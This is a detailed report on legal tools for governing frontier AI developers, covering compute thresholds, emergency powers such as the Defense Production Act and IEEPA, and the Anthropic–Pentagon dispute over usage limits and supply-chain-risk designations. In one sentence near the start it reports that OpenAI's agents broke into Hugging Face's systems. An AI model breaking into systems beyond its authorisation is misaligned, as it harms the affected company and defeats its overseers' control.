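# Legal frameworks for governing frontier AI development, and how current regulation could be shaped

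## Frontier AI development and the kinds of law that reach it

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. These frontier models write text and software, interpret images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little direction. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build them, and most of the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are American. Governments can regulate or influence these companies through a few laws written specifically for AI, including the European Union's AI Act, and through older powers that legislators created for wartime production, exports, government purchasing or consumer protection. Officials have already applied some of these older powers to AI and could apply others.

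The word "frontier" has no single agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes. In the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, it covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This relative definition keeps up with the technology, but a company that has just begun to train a model cannot know whether the model will qualify. The main American and European texts therefore rely on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

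Lawmakers felt little urgency until 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how a White House executive order on advanced AI, an OpenAI proposal for a federal framework and a bipartisan draft bill came within days of each other in early June of that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act.

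### From chips to release

Building a frontier model requires many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* treats this infrastructure as the first of three stages, followed by development and deployment. Chips are physical goods made by a few companies and shipped across borders, so a government can require a licence to export them. It can also require cloud companies to check who is renting them.

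Training comes next. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive part, the model processes a very large body of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers then improve it with fine-tuning on narrower data and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score. Law can apply during training, before the model is finished. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

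Developers also use models internally, sometimes for months before release, to write software and do research. A law that regulates only products on sale misses this stage. California's SB 53 covers it by requiring developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, by default every three months. Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use is less clear. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A developer might argue that pure research meets neither condition, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites the legal scholar Pistillo, who reads the Act as covering internal use with only narrow exceptions.

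Release is the most familiar point of control. A developer can offer a model as an online service, which it can later change or withdraw, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which nobody can reliably undo. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model at or before release. Giving outside testers access does not count as release under the law, so a developer can have a model tested without having to publish the report.

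### Six kinds of legal instrument

A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, can impose new duties on every company in a field, set penalties and create an agency to enforce them. No other instrument can do all of this. But statutes are slow to pass and amend. California's legislature approved an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A statute's wording is also fixed when it passes, which is a problem when the technology changes within months.

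Agency rules fill in the details of statutes. An agency can make binding rules only where a statute gives it the power, and in the United States it must normally publish a proposal and take comments first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, would require large developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks, and would give an official in the Commerce Department 180 days to issue rules on what every framework must contain. Agencies also publish guidance, which does not bind courts. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are an example, but developers have good reason to follow them because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

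An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it can take effect the same day. It gives the president no new power over private companies, so an order that compels them must rely on a statute for authority. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest models under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. His own order of June 2026 asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full release. Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, describe the review as voluntary.

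A government can use contracts to impose requirements that it has no power to impose directly. US courts generally let the president attach conditions to federal purchases if the conditions are reasonably closely related to economical and efficient procurement. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, safety conditions in AI contracts would probably pass that test. A company can avoid the conditions by giving up government business. The Institute suggests narrowing this gap by barring contractors from dealing with companies that don't follow the conditions, which it considers novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court.

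Judges have largely developed the law of liability. Under tort law, a person harmed by a company's carelessness can sue for compensation without a legislature acting first. The threat of damages may make a developer more careful, but courts don't inspect models in advance. A damages suit comes after the harm, and the injured person has to prove what caused it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen dangerous capabilities.

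A treaty binds only the states that join it. It can stop those governments from undercutting one another's rules and, as Ansari points out, can set up shared certification bodies that no country could build alone. Binding a company usually requires a domestic statute as well. Congress, for example, passed a separate act to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In the United States, each of these instruments also has to fit a federal system. Congress can legislate only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it. The broadest is commerce among the states and with foreign countries, which is why the FRONTIER Act repeats the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" throughout. States need no such grant to regulate business and safety, and a state can apply its rules to companies from elsewhere that do business there. Federal law displaces state law, or preempts it, if a valid federal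 statute conflicts with the state law or if Congress has reserved the subject to itself. Where Congress has not acted, states have considerable freedom to regulate, and California used it to pass SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. SB 53 takes a milder approach for one of its duties, by allowing California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter.

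### What governments try to do with them

A government can have four roles in relation to a frontier developer. As a customer, it buys models and sets the terms of sale. As an overseer, it demands information, tests models and checks that developers follow the rules. As a restrictor, it forbids something or requires permission for it, as with an export licence or the US government's order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models. As an owner, it holds shares in a company or runs the work itself. The Global Network Initiative sorts government action differently, into binding rules, non-binding standards, investment, procurement and informal pressure. Informal pressure can accompany any of the four roles.

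The roles conflict. A military customer may want a model quickly when a careful overseer would delay it, and a government that holds shares in a developer loses money when it restricts that developer's sales. It therefore matters which office holds which power. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, the FRONTIER Act would give two of the roles to the Department of Commerce. The department would write the rules for safety frameworks, and its Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

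The Institute for Law & AI divides full oversight into three functions. The first is tracking and licensing the hardware for frontier systems, the second is tracking and licensing the creation of the models, and the third is licensing their dissemination. Tracking means the government knows who has the chips or who is training which models. Licensing goes much further, since nobody may proceed without permission.

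The Institute concludes that the US government could not do all this under existing law, and its survey of the available powers supports that conclusion. The DPA supports demands for information, but the government has mostly used that power for one-off industry surveys. Export controls can require licences for chips and unpublished software, but they generally do not cover openly published software. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies to transactions with a foreign element and exempts "informational materials", and lawyers do not know whether that exemption covers model weights. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, one case at a time. Together, these powers would allow the government a fair amount of tracking and some licensing at the border, but little control over a domestic company that trains a model in the US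 and takes no federal money. The memo predates SB 53, which added reporting duties for such companies but no licence requirement.

### Compute thresholds

All of these schemes need a way to identify the models they cover. They usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

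The case for compute thresholds rests on the observation that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, along with data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Practical abilities also grow, but less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored. Compute also has practical advantages for regulators. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a developer can estimate it before training, an outsider can verify it afterwards, and the cost of large runs keeps universities and small firms below the threshold.

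The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a simple rule for estimating it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the weights. The rule suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Take such a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

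6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is equivalent to roughly 25,000 Nvidia H100-type chips running at half their peak speed for 90 days. The legal result depends on the jurisdiction.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Above |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Below |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Enacted 2025 | Below |
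| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Below |

The example model is just below the American threshold, but further training could take it over. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that used 5 per cent more compute on these would reach 1.008 × 10^26 and become a frontier developer under California law. Measurement also matters, because the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates with a 30 per cent error margin in the annex to its guidelines. For this model, that means anything from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26.

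The more serious problem is that capability can rise without the compute count rising. By one estimate, better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission counts the compute that generates those outputs if they are not public, but not the compute that trained the larger model. Fine-tuning can also change what a model does, and it typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

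As Ansari points out, the thresholds in the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 also ignore compute spent after training, such as when a model reasons at greater length before it answers, or produces many answers and keeps the best. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that uses more compute when it answers.

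Compute is also an imprecise guide to danger. Executive Order 14110 reflected this by setting a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that the link between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Defenders of thresholds accept most of Hooker's premises, but reply that thresholds should be used to identify which models deserve a closer look, and that somebody must have the power to revise them.

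The existing texts differ considerably on that last point. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in that category. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. That would help when cheaper chips bring ordinary models over the threshold, but not when a dangerous model needs less compute. Only the European scheme can cover such a model without a new statute.

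## Emergency and secrecy powers over private companies

The United States has no federal statute in force written for frontier AI developers, so a president who wants to act quickly against one has to rely on older emergency laws. The broadest is the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, with seven titles, and let four of them expire in 1953. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, those four covered requisitioned property, wage and price ceilings, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate loans. The remaining three let the president direct private contracts (Title I), pay companies to expand production (Title III), and demand information (Title VII, section 705).

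All of these powers serve the "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. According to the Institute for Law & AI, official guidance allows agencies to use Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, and researchers have warned that frontier models could contribute to all four. Critics think the term now covers almost anything. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the law as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to intervene in the economy.

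### Title I: priority orders and allocation

Most uses of Title I are routine. The president has delegated the power to six agencies, which can "rate" a contract as necessary for national defense. The company must then fill that order before unrated ones, and orders rated DX before those rated DO. BIS, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, administers the system. A rated order to a frontier developer would put the government's requests to a model ahead of other customers' unrated ones. Agencies regularly place rated orders, including for software, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats this part of the law as well established. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act also protects companies that comply from damages claims by customers whose orders are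 delayed as a result.

Title I contains two stronger powers. The president can require a capable company to accept a contract it does not want, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. It has barely used the power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein cites. Baker considers it the kind of wording that executive branch lawyers add to a bill when nobody is scrutinizing it.

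During the pandemic, the government used Title I mostly in its routine form, through priority orders. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the health department used these orders to make companies produce N95 masks and ventilators on a government timetable. The Pentagon and the health department used them to speed up supplies for vaccine development. Accounts differ on whether the government also used its allocation power. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the government has not used that power since the Cold War, while Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies. The Institute's statement seems too strong, because in April 2020 FEMA issued a rule that expressly allocated certain respirators, masks and gloves to domestic use and barred their export without FEMA's approval. Even then, officials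 used Title I to obtain more of a product or keep it in the country, not to stop a company from developing something.

Before allocating a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, presents these findings as a condition for all of Title I, but the Defense Production Act requires them only for controls on general civilian distribution.

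Some proposals would use these powers to give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis, or to chips that private buyers have already ordered. The Institute also describes how Title I could support a partial licensing scheme, in which the government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet requirements set by BIS, or order a company that fails to meet them to put other work ahead of frontier models. Allocating chips is closer to what the government did with copper, at least while chips are in short supply. Ordering a developer to do other work would use a law meant to increase production to prevent it. The Institute calls the whole approach unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely.

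### Title III: money for production

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies that expand production of something the country needs for defense, but it doesn't compel anyone to take part. For purchases and subsidies, the president must personally determine that the product is essential and that Title III is the most cost-effective and expedient way to make up the shortfall. The president must also notify Congress, and spending above $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress. Presidents can waive many of these requirements. For example, President Trump waived statutory requirements to support oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

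During the pandemic, the Pentagon used Title III to award $133 million for N95 masks and $138 million for vaccine supplies. The closest use of Title III to AI is President Biden's March 2023 determination, which authorised spending on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities in the 2027 budget, more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion Congress had provided since 2020.

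The government could attach safety or reporting conditions to this money, as the Institute suggests. A company building a chip-packaging plant might well accept them, but a frontier developer that can raise capital elsewhere could decline the money. Title III is therefore better suited to influencing the supply of hardware than to overseeing models.

### Section 705: compelled information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) authorises the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where he needs it to administer the act. A company that wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used it to survey industries, including information and communications technology in a survey completed in 2022. BIS last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994,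 before the current technology existed. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H.W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 went further than a survey by requiring ongoing reports, including from companies that only planned to develop very large models. Companies had to describe their training runs and the security around them, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

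Commerce had begun demanding these reports by late January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order, and with it the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025.

Opponents argued that the DPA is about production and cannot support restrictions, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute considers both arguments legally dubious. The order required developers to report information but did not forbid any model, and section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency. The reporting duty's indefinite duration was a more serious weakness, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. The order was revoked before any court decided whether the DPA authorized it. A later president could therefore restore the duty with a new order while section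 705 is in force, though a developer could still challenge it.

### The threat against Anthropic

The second attempt to apply the DPA to AI concerned the military's use of a model. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that he would invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had directed that, within 180 days, every Defense Department AI contract permit "any lawful use".

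Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably referring to Title I. Whether Title I would have worked depends on what the government demanded. Rozenshtein distinguishes between requiring the company to supply its existing model without the contractual limits and requiring it to retrain the model to remove safety restrictions.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not clearly allow the government to order a product that a company does not make. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security say it does, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules partly support him, since they let a company reject a rated order for an item or service it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also become more suspicious of agencies that derive vast powers from vague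 wording.

If the government wanted only the existing Claude under new terms, it could place a priority order and argue that the product was unchanged, with the same weights and capabilities. Anthropic would reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the government was ordering a new product. Under the BIS rules, a company may normally refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but again Commerce can override this. The government could also rely on allocation, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the DPA's application to AI, thought neither side's case a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein considers the breadth of the allocation clause a modest advantage for the government.

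Forced retraining would be much harder to defend. A retrained model has different weights and behaves differently, so it looks like a new product. The government has a textual argument, since the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. But the nearest precedent is unfavorable. The FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a federal magistrate judge in New York denied the request in one of the cases. The government would have a stronger position than the FBI did, because the DPA expressly grants a power to compel, while the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. A court might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its product. Retraining could also raise a free speech objection if courts treat a developer's training choices as expression.

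Many practical demands would fall between these two. Developers often block certain requests with filters that are separate from the model, and switching off a filter for one customer resembles a change of terms. Fine-tuning a version to refuse less often is closer to retraining because it changes the weights, even if it takes little work. The government might also ask for a copy of the weights and do the fine-tuning itself. The dispute would then be about whether it can allocate the weights at all.

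Bullock expected that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which a court can sometimes do within days. The government could also succeed by threatening an order without issuing one. Baker observes that simply having a power can be enough to get results in negotiation, and Anthropic was isolated because other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

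Anthropic held to its limits. When the deadline came, the government designated the company a supply chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order, and the designation led to litigation. The two approaches were hard to reconcile, because a DPA order would have implied that Claude was essential to national defense, while the designation implied that Claude endangered it. Since the government issued no DPA order, no court has decided whether Title I can remove a developer's usage limits.

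### How long the DPA lasts

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals by Congress. The powers lapsed for about six weeks after 30 September 2025. In November 2025, a funding law revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense act of December 2025 then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the report's 2026 edition. Title I was therefore in force when Hegseth threatened to use it.

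The latest renewal was part of another funding law, H.R. 6500, which President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). It moved the powers' expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and changed nothing else in the DPA (Congressional Record, 2026). As of early December, Congress had not extended the powers again. If they lapse, the president can't use the DPA to issue new priority orders or demand reports from developers. A few provisions are permanent, including section 708, which covers voluntary agreements between companies, and the protection for companies that obeyed earlier orders.

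A longer renewal could come with new limits. The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the law to 30 September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I's priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Hegseth's threat cited no such declaration, so the bill would have required one first. That is a small extra step, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. The bill had no Senate companion by August. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension, into early 2027, among several possible outcomes for the programmes that expire on 11 December.

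### IEEPA: foreign transactions in an emergency

IEEPA, passed in 1977, has no expiry date, but it applies only where there is a foreign connection. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents mostly use the law for sanctions. A company that violates an order faces large civil fines, and individuals who do so wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

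This makes IEEPA useful for controlling who abroad can obtain or finance AI. Executive Order 14110 used it to direct Commerce to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who train large models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but did not complete it before the order was revoked. The Treasury did complete a rule on investment, which took effect in January 2025 and used IEEPA to prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. IEEPA gives the president much less basis for acting against a US company that trains a model at home, with its own chips and for American customers. Foreign shareholders or users might supply the necessary foreign interest, but an order on that basis would most naturally cover dealings with those people, not the training itself.

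IEEPA exempts informational materials in any format, and its examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because the app carries users' videos and other material across borders. A developer could argue that model weights are a data file and a model's answers are plainly information, so the exemption covers both. The government would reply that people use weights to perform tasks, so they are more like a machine than a film. The argument matters most for openly published weights, which anyone abroad can download.

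In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further by holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports. Taxing imports is a distinct and very important power, and the Court was unwilling to infer it from such a general word. A president who relied on the same word to create a licensing system for American models would face a similar objection. Orders that block a named foreign buyer or prohibit a type of foreign investment are safer, because the statute mentions blocking and prohibiting. Rozenshtein thinks the ruling also weakens broad readings of the DPA, but to a lesser extent, because Congress clearly meant that law to let presidents direct parts of the economy.

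### Communications, patents and nuclear secrets

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president suspend the federal rules for any device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. Read literally, that includes almost every computer. The power to close or take over equipment is narrower and covers only radio stations and devices that could serve as long-range navigational aids, which excludes data centres. The next subsection covers wired communications, which data centres depend on, but it requires a state or threat of war. Cutting a data centre's connections would stop customers from reaching a model but would not make the developer test or report on it. The Institute for Law & AI ranks section 606(c) among the less promising powers for overseeing AI.

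Secrecy laws restrict what a company may disclose, including about its own inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Thousands of these orders are in force. Each lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. The Act lets inventors claim compensation for damage caused by an order.

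The Act is less useful for frontier models because the process normally starts with a patent application, and developers keep their weights and most of their training methods as trade secrets rather than patenting them. It is a better fit for chip designs, which companies do patent. Even then, an order forbids disclosure but doesn't stop the company from continuing its research.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as information on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them and the use of that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. Lawyers call this "born secret". Courts have rarely tested the doctrine. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article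 on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

The restricted data category does not cover AI models as such, and Congress would have to pass a new law to give training methods or weights the same automatic secrecy. The category does fit one danger well, because a workable description of a nuclear weapon produced by a model could be restricted data even if no official had ever classified it. The model's weights are a harder case because they contain no readable design but might let a user obtain one. If the weights counted as restricted data, the developer would need government permission to share its own model, and most of its staff could not lawfully access it.

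## Government contracts, shareholdings and ownership

The government can also gain influence over a frontier model by buying access to it. The contract sets out what the model may do for an agency, and an agency that dislikes the developer's terms can refuse to buy. The government can go further by acquiring shares in a developer, taking a controlling stake or taking over the whole company. Each step gives it more control but usually requires clearer authority from Congress and much more money.

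### How a contract limits a model's use

Developers restrict their customers by training a model to refuse certain requests, adding separate safeguards that detect or block harmful activity, and making customers accept a usage policy. The first two affect what the model does, while the policy is only a promise by the customer.

Anthropic's arrangement with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, relied heavily on that promise. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce its usage policy by technical means, and the monitoring safeguard in Claude Gov could not block anything. The policy permitted foreign intelligence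 analysis and offensive cyber operations, and its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans.

At first, the department did not regard these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department asked the company to remove all its usage restrictions.

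Under the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth ordered in January 2026, only the law and the department's own rules limit use, not the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it.

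Amodei's point about surveillance also shows that a contract can do little on its own. If the law is out of date, a usage policy restricts only one supplier's model, and the department can buy a model from another supplier. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" lets the officials who want to use the model decide what to do where the law has gaps, and only Congress can close those gaps for every supplier.

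### Two designations under two laws

Anthropic refused the term on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation lets an agency exclude a supplier from government systems on security grounds and gives the supplier fewer procedural protections than a contractor normally has. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

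Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under the newer statute.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense law enacted after a 2010 Senate report on tampering with military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
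| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the older statute covers covert acts and hacks by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department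 has deployed it. The department also tests every new version before using it.

The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many defense suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in its public disagreement with the department. She also thought the security rationale was a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

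Lin also found procedural failures. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth stated that conclusion, but the record contained no evidence that the department had considered alternatives. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and penalized it without a prior hearing. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to military contractors. Lin accepted, however, that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

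Supporters of the department think Lin gave too little weight to a military customer's needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. That concern is reasonable, but the department could have addressed it by ending the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

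### Why the appeals court upheld the other designation

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. The majority treated training as a way to "manipulate" a product because Anthropic uses it to build restrictions into Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

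This reasoning connects the usage policy to the model itself: a prohibition in a contract cannot make software fail, but a developer that trains its next model to follow the prohibition could make it refuse a military task. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority pointed to refusals that government users had already encountered and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Judge Lin had found similar evidence weak. The refusals she considered involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

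The two courts also drew different conclusions from the fact that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. Lin saw no emergency, since the department decides when to adopt a new version. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the department cannot keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted a complete exclusion as a reasonable alternative to examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later argued its case to the department and lost.

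Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

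The rulings can coexist because they apply different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law, which requires an adversary. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin reviewed more government actions than the majority did, including the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, where the evidence of punishment was stronger. Even so, both courts reviewed decisions that the same official made about the same dispute on a single day.

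The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it in their other business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the 2018 law could be used against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. That seems right, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. An agency would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority required little evidence for the second finding.

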